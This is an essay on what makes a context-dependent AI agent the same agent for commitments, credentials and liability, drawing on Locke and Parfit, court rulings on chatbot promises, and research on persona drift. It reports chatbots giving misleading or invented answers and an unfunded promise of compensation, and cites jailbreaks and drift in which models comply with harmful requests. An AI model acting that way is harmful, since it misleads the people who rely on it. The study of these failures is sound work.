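# What makes a context-dependent AI agent the same agent for accountability purposes

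## The parts of an AI agent and the main accounts of identity over time

An AI agent is a computer system that uses a trained model, usually a large language model, to pursue a task over many steps. It reads messages, picks an action, carries it out through other software and adjusts to the result. Companies use agents to write code, answer customers and order supplies. Anyone who deals with an agent may later need to know whether it is the same one they dealt with before. For example, a supplier wants the buyer to honour an order, a bank wants an access key to stay with the agent that received it, and someone who has lost money wants to know who or what caused the loss.

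These questions are seldom hard to answer for people, because a person has one body, changes slowly and has no duplicates. Philosophers have argued since the seventeenth century over what makes someone the same person at different times. They have tested their answers on imaginary people whose minds are transferred, divided or copied, and several of these operations are routine maintenance for AI agents.

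### One agent taken apart

In an invented example, a chain of bakeries sets up an agent called Tally to buy its flour. In March, Tally agrees by email to take 40 tonnes from a mill in September at a fixed price. The chain is both Tally's *operator*, the organisation that sets it up and runs it, and its *principal*, the organisation it acts for.

Tally's *weights* are the trained numbers that make up its model. A developer runs them in its data centres, where thousands of other customers' agents use the same weights at the same time, perhaps including the mill's own sales agent. Use does not normally change the weights, so anything Tally has learned about the mill must be stored elsewhere. When the developer releases a new model, the bakery chain can move Tally onto it in an afternoon and keep the name.

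The *standing instructions* are a page or two of text setting out the job, the spending limits and the tone to take. An employee can rewrite them in a minute. The *memory* is a store of notes and past messages that someone can edit, wipe, copy into another agent or share among several agents. Tally's *tools* are the email account, the ordering system and the payment card, and other agents in the company may use the same logins. The *controlling software* gathers the instructions, the latest message and any relevant notes, sends them to the model, carries out whatever action the model's reply calls for, stores a note of the result and starts again.

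Everything the model receives at one such step is its *context*, and one conversation or task with its accumulated context is a *thread*. Tally may have thirty threads open at once. The thread in which it bargains with the mill contains nothing from the thread in which it bargains with the mill's competitor, unless the controlling software passes a note between them through memory. A thread also doesn't belong to one machine. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026), a law article on liability for AI agents, points out that a single conversation can move between many computing chips around the world. Each of those chips also serves other people's conversations in the meantime.

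When a thread grows too long for the model to take in, the controlling software may replace the early part with a summary. *Persistent Identity in AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent that, after several sessions of work with a user, asks a question the user answered an hour earlier. The paper describes the agent before and after the summary as behaving like two different entities. Yet the weights, instructions and tools may not have changed.

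A *configuration* is a particular combination of weights, instructions, memory, tools and controlling software. Tally's *dispositions*, its tendencies to act in certain ways in certain circumstances, come from its whole configuration and from the thread. Arbel and colleagues trace an agent's objectives to its training, its instructions, its users' requests and its accumulated memories, a mixture they think no human fully controls or observes. In a *fork*, the chain copies the entire configuration, say on a Tuesday night, and runs two Tallies from Wednesday, each with the March agreement in its notes.

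Philosophers disagree over which of these things a user is dealing with. The blogger Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, lists four candidates that the philosopher David Chalmers considers: the model, the hardware that serves it, a "virtual instance" of the model spread over several machines, and the thread. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, favours virtual entities tied to threads of conversational memory. Sekatskaya (2026), in *Against Coercion*, similarly argues that the subject is the virtual instance, because within a single chat session the model's internal processing carries information, beliefs and intentions forward from step to step. That answer is attractive for a conversation but awkward for the mill, since the thread that agreed to the price closed in March and the flour is due in September.

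### Two kinds of sameness and two questions

By September, Tally might have new weights, revised instructions, a summarised memory and a duplicate, and an email to the old address would still bring a reply signed "Tally". Whether this is the same agent depends partly on what "same" means. *Reasons and Persons*, by the British philosopher Derek Parfit (1984), distinguishes two senses, and a shared name establishes neither. Parfit's example is billiard balls. Two white balls that are exactly alike are *qualitatively* identical, but they are still two balls. If one is painted red, it is no longer exactly like the ball it was yesterday, but it is *numerically* identical with that ball because it is still the same object. Similarly, two agent threads that open at the same instant with the same context are qualitatively identical but numerically distinct. Tally with a new spending limit differs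 qualitatively from Tally last week but may well be numerically the same agent.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Identity* entry separates two questions about numerical identity. The population question is how many people there are at a given moment. The persistence question is whether someone who exists at one time is someone who exists at another. Arbel and colleagues open with a story that raises both questions for AI. In an imagined 2030, a household assistant makes seventeen copies of itself to fix a slow internet connection and brings in other companies' agents to help. Three months later, two FBI agents arrive because an AI somewhere in the chain approved a route through a defence contractor's network. The population question here is whether the original and its copies are one agent or eighteen, and the persistence question is whether anything now running is the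 agent that approved the route. Counting the copies would not answer the persistence question, because some of the helpers have since shut down and nobody can trace the one whose build number appears in the report.

Neither question can be answered until someone decides what counts as an agent. *Agent Identity Evals* (2025) says that what stays the same over time depends on the level of abstraction at which one identifies "an agent". If the agent is the model, Tally may be the same agent as the mill's sales agent it bargains with. Treating each thread as an agent instead would make Tally thirty agents by lunchtime.

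### Locke's forensic term

John Locke argued in *Of Identity and Diversity*, a chapter he added to his *Essay Concerning Human Understanding* in 1694, that what makes something the same over time depends on what kind of thing it is. A mass of matter stops being the same mass when it loses an atom, but an oak or a horse stays the same while its matter changes, because one organised life continues. Locke also distinguished a man, who is a living animal of a certain shape, from a person, who is a thinking being that can consider itself the same thinking thing at different times and places. He held that a person extends back exactly as far as that person's consciousness of past acts and thoughts.

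Locke drew the distinction for a practical purpose. He called "person" "a forensic term, appropriating actions and their merit", meaning that it settles whose act something was and who may justly be rewarded or punished for it. If a prince's consciousness moved into a cobbler's body, the resulting person would be accountable only for the prince's deeds, although everyone else would take him for the cobbler. Two consciousnesses that shared one body, one by day and one by night, with no access to each other, would be two persons, while a single consciousness that alternated between two bodies would be one person. Tally presents similar cases. Two threads that share no notes are much like the two consciousnesses in one body, and a thread that moves between machines resembles the single consciousness with two bodies, except that a stored text links its stages.

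Locke knew that courts do not follow his test. They punish a man for what he did when drunk even if he remembers none of it, because the prosecution can prove the deed and the man cannot prove that he was unconscious of it. The second part of that reasoning is weaker for AI agents when the operator keeps full logs, because anyone can then check what was and was not in a thread's context.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Locke on Personal Identity* entry quotes the two best-known objections to the theory. Joseph Butler argued in 1736 that it is circular, because being conscious of being the same person presupposes that one is the same person and so cannot be what makes one the same person. For example, someone can remember paying a fine only if she paid it, and if she didn't, even a vivid impression of paying is not a memory. We therefore have to know who paid before we can tell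 the memories from the impressions. A common reply replaces memory with "quasi-memory", which is like memory but does not require that the rememberer had the original experience.

Butler's problem is easy to see in software. If someone copies the note "I agreed to buy 40 tonnes from the mill" into a rival bakery's agent, that agent may report, in the first person, an agreement it never made. Detecting the error requires a record of where the note came from, because the note itself doesn't reveal it. Locke noticed that a mind might have another's act represented to it as its own, but he trusted the goodness of God to prevent this, and there is no such assurance for a database.

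In 1785, Thomas Reid objected to Locke's memory test with a case about forgetting. A boy is flogged for robbing an orchard. As a young officer he captures an enemy standard, and late in life he becomes a general. The officer remembers the flogging. The general remembers capturing the standard but has completely forgotten the flogging. By the memory test, the general is the officer and the officer is the boy, yet the general is not the boy. This is a contradiction, because identity is transitive: if A is B and B is C, then A is C. Some scholars answer that Locke never meant memory by "consciousness". Others accept the objection and revise the test to allow a chain of memories, so that the general is the boy because he remembers what the officer did, and the officer remembered what the boy did.

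### Parfit's definitions

Parfit built on the chain of memories by adding other direct connections between a mind at two times. These include the link between an intention and the later act that carries it out, and the persistence of a belief, a desire or a character trait.

- *Psychological connectedness* is the holding of particular direct psychological connections. It comes in degrees, from a single connection to many thousands.
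- *Psychological continuity* is the holding of overlapping chains of strong connectedness.

"Strong" has a threshold. Parfit thought that no precise definition of "enough" connections could be plausible, but he proposed that there are enough if the connections over any day number at least half of those that hold, day by day, in the life of nearly every actual person. Strong connectedness cannot by itself be what identity consists in, because it is not transitive. A man may be strongly connected to himself yesterday, and so on back through each day, and only weakly connected to himself twenty years ago. Continuity is transitive, and it goes into what Parfit called the Psychological Criterion. On this criterion, X today is the same person as Y at some past time if and only if

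1. X is psychologically continuous with Y,
2. this continuity has the right kind of cause, and
3. no different person is also psychologically continuous with Y.

Personal identity, on this view, just consists in facts of this kind. There is no further fact about who someone is.

The second condition comes in three versions. The Narrow version requires the normal cause, which for human memory includes the continued existence of the brain. The Wide version allows any reliable cause, and the Widest allows any cause at all. Parfit illustrated the difference with a machine that destroys a traveller's body on Earth, radios the exact state of every cell to Mars and builds a replica there. The traveller dies on the Narrow version but survives on the other two. The difference matters much less for an AI agent, because copying stored data from one machine to another is the normal way its earlier states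 cause its later ones. The third condition rules out branching. Without it, a person who divided or an agent that forked would be numerically identical with two different things, which is impossible.

The threshold is hard to apply to Tally. Its baseline comes from the daily lives of nearly all actual people, but there is no comparable population of ordinary agents, and no reason to use a day as the unit for something with thirty threads open at once. The result also depends on what counts as a connection. If beliefs stored in the weights count, then Tally on Monday has a great many connections with every agent that runs on those weights on Tuesday, including a competitor's. If only notes and plans count, wiping one file ends Tally, even though its model and instructions are unchanged. Sekatskaya, who applies the psychological view to software, sets a requirement between these two: a lasting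 agent would need a memory that carries beliefs, intentions and dispositions from one session to the next, with a stable core that changes slowly if at all.

### Bodies, organisms and life stories

The main rivals to the psychological view base identity on something physical. Bernard Williams, who defended a physical view, imagined a man named Charlie whose memories are replaced with those of Guy Fawkes. If physical continuity determines identity, the man is still Charlie, with new memories. On the simplest bodily view, as *Persons, Animals* states it, creatures like us last as long as our bodies do, whether or not we are conscious or even alive. Applied to AI, this would mean that an agent lasts as long as its machine. The view works badly in a data centre, where one thread uses many chips and one chip serves many threads, but it might suit some robots. Alexander and Simon (2026), in *AI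 Rights with an Off-Switch*, think that persistent identity may be easier to certify in a robot whose own hardware holds its long-term memory, does all of its thinking and no other agent's, and allows no backup.

Eric Olson defends animalism, the view that human people are organisms and persist as organisms do. If surgeons moved your brain into another head, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry explains, you would stay behind with an empty skull, and someone else would have acquired a new brain. Most people find that hard to accept. Animalists reply that we do appear to be organisms, and that their rivals must otherwise explain how a person and a thinking animal can be in the same place at once. No AI agent is an organism, so the theory doesn't apply directly to Tally. The closest software equivalent to the continuing life of Locke's oak is perhaps the running installation, the controlling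 software that keeps taking in messages and storing results while people replace its parts. In that sense, Tally would survive new weights and an emptied memory, but a copy started elsewhere would not be Tally.

Marya Schechtman is the philosopher most closely associated with the narrative account. In *Personal identity*, Schechtman (2011) summarises narrative views as holding that persons are narrative in form and that the unity of a person's life is the unity of a story. For Tally, such an account would track its self-description as the bakeries' buyer and its history of settling a price with the mill in March and seeing the order through. But an agent can recite its story without acting on it. *Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents* (2026) distinguishes three layers of identity, which are implementation, functional commitments and the narrative self-model. It shows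 that an agent may state its name, role, constraints and goals on different turns without ever having all of them active at once. A test of whether the agent can recall them may therefore give false confidence. A supplier who asks Tally who it is will learn what its self-description contains, but less about how it will act in September.

### The three jobs of identity

Alexander and Simon read Locke's forensic term as supporting responsibility in two directions, backward to blame and punishment and forward to promise and contract. Dealings with software also involve credentials, such as a certificate or key that shows a stranger what an agent may do or how well it has performed. Identity therefore has three jobs, which are to bind someone to a commitment, to make a credential reliable, and to make someone answerable for an act. In each of the nine cases that follow, the question is who or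 what can do each job. The *bearer* of a commitment, credential or responsibility is whatever it attaches to, which may be a thread, a configuration, a company or a human being.

None of this assumes that AI agents are conscious or persons. Locke reserved "person" for beings capable of following a law and of feeling happiness and misery. Alexander and Simon judge that present language models do not meet the leading criteria for natural personhood. Even Arbel and colleagues, who want the law to act on AI agents directly, base their case only on incentives.

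A commitment is useful because it outlasts changes in the one who made it, though perhaps not all changes. Parfit (1973), in *Later selves and moral principles*, suggested that when only weak connections remain between a person and the earlier self who made a promise, it becomes more plausible that the promise has lapsed. He did not think this strictly followed, since a later self might inherit commitments, as children perhaps inherit those of their parents. He also considered the person who receives a promise, using the example of a young Russian socialist who is due to inherit large estates. The socialist signs a document that will give the land to the peasants and that he can revoke only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks, and in middle age he does ask. She may feel that this man cannot release her from the promise, because she made it to somebody else.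 The mill would face a similar puzzle if Tally had told it in March to ignore any later cancellation. For the order itself, the mill need not care how closely September's Tally resembles March's, provided that the bakery chain takes responsibility for both.

Resemblance matters a great deal for a credential. Suppose an auditor tests Tally in March, finds that it never exceeds its spending limit and issues a certificate. In June the chain changes the weights. The certificate still passes verification because the name and key match, but the auditor never tested this configuration. A fresh copy of the March configuration would be more likely to behave as certified, even though it is numerically distinct from the agent that took the test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry makes a similar point about fingerprints, which may be good evidence that you are the culprit but are not what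 makes you who you are. A working key is also limited evidence, because it shows only who controls the key.

Being answerable for an act can mean having to explain it, compensate for it, undergo correction or take punishment. Suppose Tally confuses two mills in August and cancels the wrong order. Any explanation is in the record of the thread that sent the cancellation. A new thread on the same weights, without that record, can only offer a plausible reconstruction. Tally has a payment card but no money of its own, so the mill will seek compensation from the bakery chain or conceivably from the developer.

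Parfit observed that whether to reform a convict, or detain him as a precaution, depends on his present state and not on his relation to the man who committed the crime. By the same reasoning, the correction should be made to whichever part of Tally now has the fault. If the fault is in the instructions, an employee can fix them quickly. If it is in the weights, every agent that runs on them needs the correction, including those that never cancelled anything.

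Punishment is the hardest to assign. Parfit suggests that a later self deserves less punishment as its connections with the offender weaken. For punishment to deter, Arbel and colleagues argue that it has to fall on the AI that misbehaved and set back that AI's own goals, which requires a lasting unit with coherent goals. Deleting the August thread would serve neither desert nor deterrence, because that thread has already finished its work and the next one will start from the same weights and instructions, with the same chance of confusing the two mills.

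## A promise made by a chatbot in one conversation

In November 2022 an Air Canada customer relied on an answer that a chatbot gave in a single conversation. The conversation was long over when the airline refused to honour the answer and the customer went to a tribunal. The mill could face the same difficulty with Tally, since the thread in which Tally gave the assurance has ended and somebody still wants it kept.

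### Moffatt v. Air Canada

The facts come from *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt looked for a flight from Vancouver to Toronto on the airline's website and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot answered that customers who had "already travelled" could still claim the reduced rate "within 90 days of the date your ticket was issued" by completing a refund form. Its answer linked the words "bereavement fares" to another page of the site, which ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt bought two one-way tickets for a total of just over 1,600 Canadian dollars. An airline employee told Moffatt by telephone that the reduced fare was about $380 each way, but there was no evidence that the employee mentioned claiming it after travel.

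Moffatt applied for the refund on 17 November and exchanged emails with the airline through the winter. In February Moffatt sent it a screenshot of the chatbot's answer. An employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and pointed out the link. The employee also wrote that the airline had noted the issue so that it could update the chatbot, but the airline still did not pay the refund.

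Air Canada argued before the tribunal that it could not be liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot, but did not explain why. The better-known version is a paraphrase by the tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, who took the airline to be suggesting that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". Rivers called this "a remarkable submission". He said the chatbot was interactive but "still just a part of Air Canada's website", and the airline was responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from a fixed page or a chatbot. Air Canada also argued that Moffatt could have found the correct policy elsewhere on the site. Rivers answered that the airline had not explained why customers should have to check one part of its website against another.

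Moffatt won on negligent misrepresentation, which requires a duty of care, an untrue or misleading statement, carelessness in making it, reasonable reliance on it and a resulting loss. Rivers ordered the airline to pay $650.88 for the difference in fares, plus interest and tribunal fees, for a total of $812.02.

None of those requirements concerns what the chatbot was or whether it meant what it wrote. Rivers did not know what kind of program it was, because Air Canada had supplied no information about it. Rivers awarded Moffatt roughly what the chatbot's answer had offered, but the legal ground was the airline's carelessness about the information on its site, not a promise. A passenger who read the same answer and did not act on it would have had no claim. Sookman's commentary *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024) describes the decision as an incremental development, since earlier law had concentrated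 on tools that companies programmed in advance.

### Later rulings in Germany and China

Two German courts have since reached results similar to the British Columbia tribunal's, though its decision does not bind courts abroad. According to DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026), the Higher Regional Court of Hamm held a medical practice liable for misrepresentations that its website's chatbot made to consumers. The court rejected the defence that the chatbot was a third party, an argument close to the one Rivers understood Air Canada to be making.

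On 9 June 2026 the Regional Court of Munich held Google liable for its AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results. *You can't blame the AI* (Heaton, 2026) recounts that the summaries had linked two Munich publishers to scams and subscription traps, although none of the cited sources made that link. Google argued that users know AI can be wrong and can check the sources. The court rejected this argument and treated the summaries as "the defendant's own statements". The ruling covers people whom Moffatt does not, because the publishers were the subject of the answer rather than customers who had relied on it.

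Heaton also reports an argument by Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders that the law should treat an AI agent as the agent of whoever deploys it. Under this theory, the chatbot is a separate party whose acts bind the company within certain limits of authority, whereas Rivers treated it as part of the company's own website. Under either theory, Air Canada has to pay for a wrong answer about its own fares. The theories could lead to different results when a chatbot offers something that no employee in its position could plausibly offer.

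The Hangzhou Internet Court in China ruled on a promise of compensation made by an AI application. In June 2025 a user surnamed Liang asked the application about a university, and it invented a campus and kept insisting that it existed. City News Service's *AI chatbot promised user US$14,000, court says it doesn't have to pay* translates the promise as "If the generated content is incorrect, I will compensate you 100,000 yuan." The application also suggested that Liang sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. Liang did, for 9,999 yuan, and lost in January 2026. Sixth Tone reports that the court held that an AI has no civil legal status and therefore cannot express a legally recognised intention. The court didn't attribute the promise to the developer either. According to Gowling WLG, a law firm, the judgment is final because neither side appealed, and it fits a wider approach in which Chinese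 courts hold providers of generative AI liable only when they are at fault.

The Canadian and Chinese decisions agree that a chatbot is not a party to anything, yet in Canada the company paid and in China nobody did. This is partly because Moffatt's claim needed only a careless statement by the airline, while Liang's claim to the 100,000 yuan needed someone who had intended to be bound. The wording probably matters too. The part of Air Canada's answer that the tribunal quotes begins "Air Canada offers", refers to "our" refund form and never uses "I", so a reader can tell who is supposed to pay. Liang's application, which had no money, wrote "I will compensate you".

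Many commercial offers will fall between these two. Hughes (2026), in *AI Chatbot Makes Reasonable Buy-Back Offer, Dealer Revokes It*, reported that a car dealer withdrew its chatbot's offer to buy back a car because the offer was too good. The reasoning in Moffatt would not settle such a dispute, because a customer who has lost nothing by relying on the offer has no claim for misrepresentation. The customer would instead have to show that the chatbot's offer was the dealer's own and was open to acceptance.

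### What the passenger was talking to

Liang's case leaves open what the word "I" referred to, a question philosophers have written about. Air Canada's chatbot may not have been a language model, but suppose that it was. Chalmers's first candidate for what a user is talking to is the model. According to Beckmann and Butlin (2026) in *Where is the Mind?*, he rejects it because a model is an abstract function, does not change as a conversation goes on, and behaves so differently across contexts that no coherent description fits it. He rejects the second candidate, the hardware instance, because conversations move between shared machines. If each machine were a separate interlocutor, Moffatt might have dealt with several in a few minutes.

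The virtual instance, the model as it runs on one conversation, avoids this problem. The online essay *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?* repeats Chalmers's comparison with an Amazon shopping cart, which is a real cart that a customer can fill even though many computers around the world sustain it. Chalmers moves on from the virtual instance only because a provider can switch models mid-conversation, for example from a standard model to one that reasons at length, and the interlocutor seems to survive the switch.

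The remaining candidate is the thread, a series of instances each of which succeeds the one before. In the definition that Congdon quotes, one instance succeeds another if it receives the other's conversational history as its own context. Chalmers likens succession to memory, and compares the resulting identities to those in the television series *Severance*, in which a worker's office self and home self share one body. He claims fairly little about what a thread is, saying that it has "quasi-beliefs", meaning that an observer can interpret its behaviour as if it had beliefs. A robot vacuum cleaner with a map also has quasi-beliefs in this sense. Moffatt's thread could quasi-believe in the 90-day rule without understanding anything about bereavement.

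Beckmann and Butlin think Chalmers should have stopped at the virtual instance. As a model works through a text, it stores intermediate results for each token (a word or part of a word), and later steps draw on them. In Llama 3 70B, which is far smaller than the leading models, they count 64,000 such links feeding into the prediction at the 101st token. Some links carry something like a plan. When researchers asked Claude for a line to rhyme with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", a representation of the word "rabbit" became active before the model began the line, and then steered the line towards that ending. A different model that took over halfway would receive the words already written but not the plan, and might finish with "habit". Beckmann and Butlin conclude that a conversation which changes models probably contains two minds, one after the other. If the same model moves to another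 server, it usually rereads the transcript and arrives at almost exactly the same internal states.

An operator that keeps both the transcript and the exact version of the model could rebuild those states months later, if a dispute depended on how the model produced an answer. But those states don't give the thread much of an intention to keep its word, since planning to the end of a line of verse is far short of planning to refund somebody in December.

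The philosopher Jonathan Birch denies that there is any lasting interlocutor. In a passage from *AI Consciousness* (2025), quoted in Keeling and Street's *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations* (2026), he writes that each step of a conversation is a separate processing event, perhaps in a different data centre, and that the sense of a companion who is present throughout is an illusion. Birch grants that the steps share a written record, but thinks this is far too little. A patient who saw a different doctor at each appointment would not be persuaded that passing on full transcripts meant they would "have the same doctor" every time. Keeling and Street reply that two doctors differ in memory and temperament, while two running copies of one model are functional duplicates. Beckmann and Butlin reply that the stored results connect the steps much more richly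 than a transcript does.

These replies weaken the analogy as an argument about minds, but it still works well for commitments. If the first doctor promised a free follow-up visit, the patient can hold the clinic to it whoever is on duty, because the clinic employs the doctors and keeps the notes. Similarly, Air Canada would owe Moffatt the money even if Birch is right that nobody persists from one message to the next.

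Shanahan (2025), in *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being*, doubts that a chatbot's "I" must always refer to the same thing. If a chatbot responds to a correction with "I am still learning, and our interaction will help me to improve", the "I" must refer to something beyond the conversation, because any improvement will come in later training. If a user objects that "you" claimed to feel happiness a few minutes ago in another window, the chatbot could reasonably deny it, and here "I" covers only the current conversation. Shanahan therefore describes two conceptions of selfhood, one for the underlying model, which runs as many simultaneous instances, and one for each instance separately. The second kind of self begins with its conversation, becomes active with each message and is dormant in between. He offers these as ways of speaking, not as discoveries about what "I" really refers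 to. That may be acceptable in philosophy, but someone who has been promised something needs "I" to mean the same thing when the promise is made and when it is due.

Keeling and Street think the interlocutor, the character a user talks to, exists in the conversation itself. They borrow Daniel Dennett's idea of a real pattern, which is roughly a regularity that lets an observer describe or predict something more efficiently than with a complete physical description. On their view, a chatbot's character is real if attributing beliefs and desires to it is the best way to predict how the conversation will go. They contrast it with Wilson, the volleyball a castaway befriends in *Cast Away*. Two castaways who separately tried to predict Wilson's moods would have no reason to agree, whereas two users can test the same guess about a chatbot and correct it in the same way. Since the pattern lies in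 the exchange between user and model, they think it can survive a change of server and even of model, much as several men in turn can be the Dread Pirate Roberts in *The Princess Bride*. A sudden "jailbreak", a prompt that radically changes the chatbot's behaviour, may replace one character with another.

All this depends on an interpretationist theory of mind, which holds that being predictable in this way is enough to have mental states. Keeling and Street present it only as a plausible case. Their theory is still useful to someone who rejects it, because it ties the character's existence to something we can check.

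### A new conversation the next day

Suppose Moffatt had opened a new chat on 12 November, with no memory carried over from the first, and asked the chatbot to confirm that it would keep its promise from the day before. For each candidate, we must ask whether that promise binds anything in the new conversation.

The hardware is easy to rule out, because one of yesterday's machines would serve the new chat only by coincidence and would hold no record of the promise. The model is present, with the same weights as the day before, but those weights contain no trace of Moffatt. If the model had made the promise, it would also have made every other promise it has generated for users, including promises on behalf of rival airlines that contradict this one.

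Either the virtual instance or the thread could count as the author of the answer, but neither is present if Moffatt opens a new chat on 12 November. The new chat starts a new context, and nothing in it succeeds yesterday's instance in Chalmers's sense. If the airline had kept the old conversation, Moffatt could reopen it and the thread would resume. But the airline might have updated the chatbot by then, since an employee later wrote that it planned to. On Chalmers's view, the same thread would then continue with a new model, while on Beckmann and Butlin's, a new mind would be reading its predecessor's words. Either way, the chatbot might well write that the airline does not accept claims after travel, but that correction would not cancel what the airline owed for the earlier mistake.

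Keeling and Street's notion of a character does not carry the promise into a new conversation either. They hold that a character exists only while a conversation brings it out, and that what remains in the weights is only a potential character. Attributing an intention to refund Moffatt to the new chatbot would also fail their test for real patterns, because it would not help an observer predict the chatbot's answers. Pasting in the screenshot would change those predictions, but the pasted text might have much the same effect on another airline's chatbot.

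Many chatbots can now store notes between conversations, a feature that Shanahan explicitly leaves out of his discussion. The new thread might then open with a record of the chatbot's assurance to this customer about a 90-day rule. It is unclear whether that would make it a successor of the old thread, since Chalmers's definition requires the conversational history to pass on and a note may preserve only one line of it. Even with the record, the new thread could not pay the customer unless the airline had given it a tool for issuing refunds, and the money would be the airline's.

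Air Canada is the only candidate that existed on both days, had the money and could process the form. It could also keep the promise without any chatbot remembering it, because Moffatt had a screenshot. A person who makes a promise is usually also the one who must keep it, so there is seldom any need to separate the two roles. In this case, the conversation thread was at most the promise's author, and the company was the one that had to keep it.

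### The chatbot's own reliability

Holding the company responsible for the chatbot's promise determines who pays, but it doesn't help a passenger decide whether to believe the chatbot. On 11 November, Moffatt needed to know whether the answer was true before buying a ticket. The right to compensation produced $812.02 fifteen months later, but it could not have shown how often the chatbot misstated the airline's policies or whether it would give the next passenger the same answer. A clerk who says "I'll see that you get your refund" adds something to the employer's obligation, because the clerk may remember the customer, feel bound and chase the payment, whereas a closed chatbot conversation adds no such assurance. Liang had even less protection, because no company was bound by the promise, and only an application unlikely to make such a promise would have helped.

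Liability improves reliability indirectly, because a company that pays for its chatbot's errors has a reason to find and correct them. The duty of reasonable care that Rivers applied also requires it to do so. The incentive is weak when each error costs a few hundred dollars and few customers sue. It also doesn't establish what the company, or anyone else, should test. The conversation ends before a tester could learn much about it, and Air Canada's solvency doesn't show how accurate its chatbot is.

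A tester needs something that recurs across conversations. The most obvious candidate is the configuration, as it was for Tally's certificate. Beckmann and Butlin suggest another, the persona, by which they mean a stable profile of dispositions that an observer can recognise in different conversations. If the helpful assistant that answers on Tuesday has the same persona as Monday's, then Monday's answers are some evidence about Tuesday's. The strength of that evidence depends on how consistently the model keeps to that persona when its instructions, tools or user change.

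## One model that behaves differently in different settings

Before relying on a persona, a tester needs to know how far the agent departs from it when its instructions, its user or the length of the conversation changes. Since 2025, researchers have measured this in several ways and found almost no difference for some models and settings, and a very large one for others.

### Five measures of an agent's identity

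*Agent Identity Evals*, by Elija Perrier and Michael Timothy Bennett, defines an agent's identity as the attributes that stay the same, within a chosen tolerance, over a chosen period. An agent may therefore keep its identity for an hour but lose it over a month. Perrier and Bennett propose five scores, each from 0 to 1. Several depend on the distance between two texts, which a computer can calculate by turning each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning.

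- *Identifiability.* Testers start the agent many times from the same instructions and ask for its name and role. The score is the share of answers that come close enough to a reference description.
- *Continuity.* Testers ask about things that came up earlier in the same session, such as an ID number they gave the agent three steps before. The score is the share of correct answers.
- *Consistency.* Testers put each question in several wordings and compare the answers in pairs. The score is the share of pairs that agree, averaged over the questions. With four wordings there are six pairs, so one odd answer out of four brings the score for that question down to 0.5.
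- *Persistence.* The agent describes itself and its goal in a series of sessions. For each session and the next, testers divide the distance between the two descriptions by the largest distance between any two in the series, and subtract the result from 1. The score is the average.
- *Recovery.* Testers mislead the agent and then correct it. The score is 1 minus the distance from its original answer after the correction, divided by that distance before the correction. A correction that cuts the distance from 0.4 to 0.1 scores 0.75.

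Perrier and Bennett tested the scores on agents built from GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, in five experiments, each focused on one measure. Every identity score in their results table is either 0 or 1. Identifiability was 0 in all five experiments. They call this a persistent failure to state the agent's name and role, but add that a less strict test might give a different result. Consistency was 1 in four experiments and 0 in the one designed to strain it, which used questions like "What is the capital of France?" GPT-4o-mini can surely answer that question, so the 0 probably reflects the threshold for counting two answers as the same. The recovery result is unclear, because the table lists 0 for the recovery experiment, but they write in their discussion that strong corrections worked.

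The fourth experiment comes closest to testing whether an agent keeps a commitment from one session to the next. Testers gave the agent a strategic goal, reset it, and started a second session with either the original instructions alone or notes retrieved from the first session. The agent scored perfectly on persistence in both conditions. But without the notes it had no record of the goal, so the score can hardly have depended on remembering it. The formula is also too crude for a test with only two sessions, because the distance between them is also the largest in the series, so a slight rewording and a complete change of goal both score about 0. Even an agent that repeats its goal perfectly may not act on it, and in the planning task that followed, the agent did better without the notes.

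In *Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents*, Perrier and Bennett propose two further scores for the gap between stating an identity and acting on it. They count a rule as active at a step only if it is present in a form that can affect the model's next output. A rule in memory that the controlling software has not retrieved is inactive. Both scores are measured over windows of several steps. The *weak persistence* score is the share of windows in which each part of the agent's identity is active in at least one step. The *strong persistence* score is the share in which all the parts are active in the same step, so it cannot exceed the weak score.

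Suppose Tally has one rule about its spending limit and another about checking new bank accounts, and a badly designed program loads the first at even-numbered steps and the second at odd-numbered ones. Both rules appear in every window of two steps but never in the same step, so weak persistence is 1 and strong persistence is 0. Tally could recite both rules to an auditor over two messages, but it would choose every action with one of them missing. Perrier and Bennett prove that such cases are possible and leave measuring how common they are to later work. A model needs all its rules active together to act on them, but it can still ignore a rule that is loaded.

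### Drift over long conversations

In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for changes of persona inside the model. They instructed three models with public weights, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B, to each play 275 roles, from editor to ghost. For every role they recorded the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. They then subtracted the average activations for the roles from the average for the model's ordinary responses. The result was a direction they called the Assistant Axis, and a model's position along it indicates how closely the model is keeping to its default character.

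The researchers then had other models play the user in 100 conversations on each of four kinds of topic, each lasting up to 15 turns. The three models stayed close to their default in coding and writing, but moved well away from it when the user worked through emotional problems or pressed them on the nature of AI. The content of the latest user message accounted for 53 to 77 per cent of the variation in the model's position, but only about 10 per cent of the variation in how far it had moved since its previous reply. "Drift" may therefore be a slightly misleading word, since the model's position depends more on what the user has just written than on where the model was before, although the user's message itself partly depends on the earlier conversation.

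Distance from the default was moderately correlated with harmful replies. When the researchers assigned a role in the first turn and made a harmful request in the second, models near the Assistant end very rarely complied. Further away, compliance depended on the role. A demon complied more often than an angel, though both were about equally far from the Assistant. Holding the activations within their normal range cut harmful replies to role-play prompts by nearly 60 per cent without lowering scores on tests of ability. Anthropic, which develops Claude and employs several of the researchers, puts the reduction at roughly 50 per cent in its summary.

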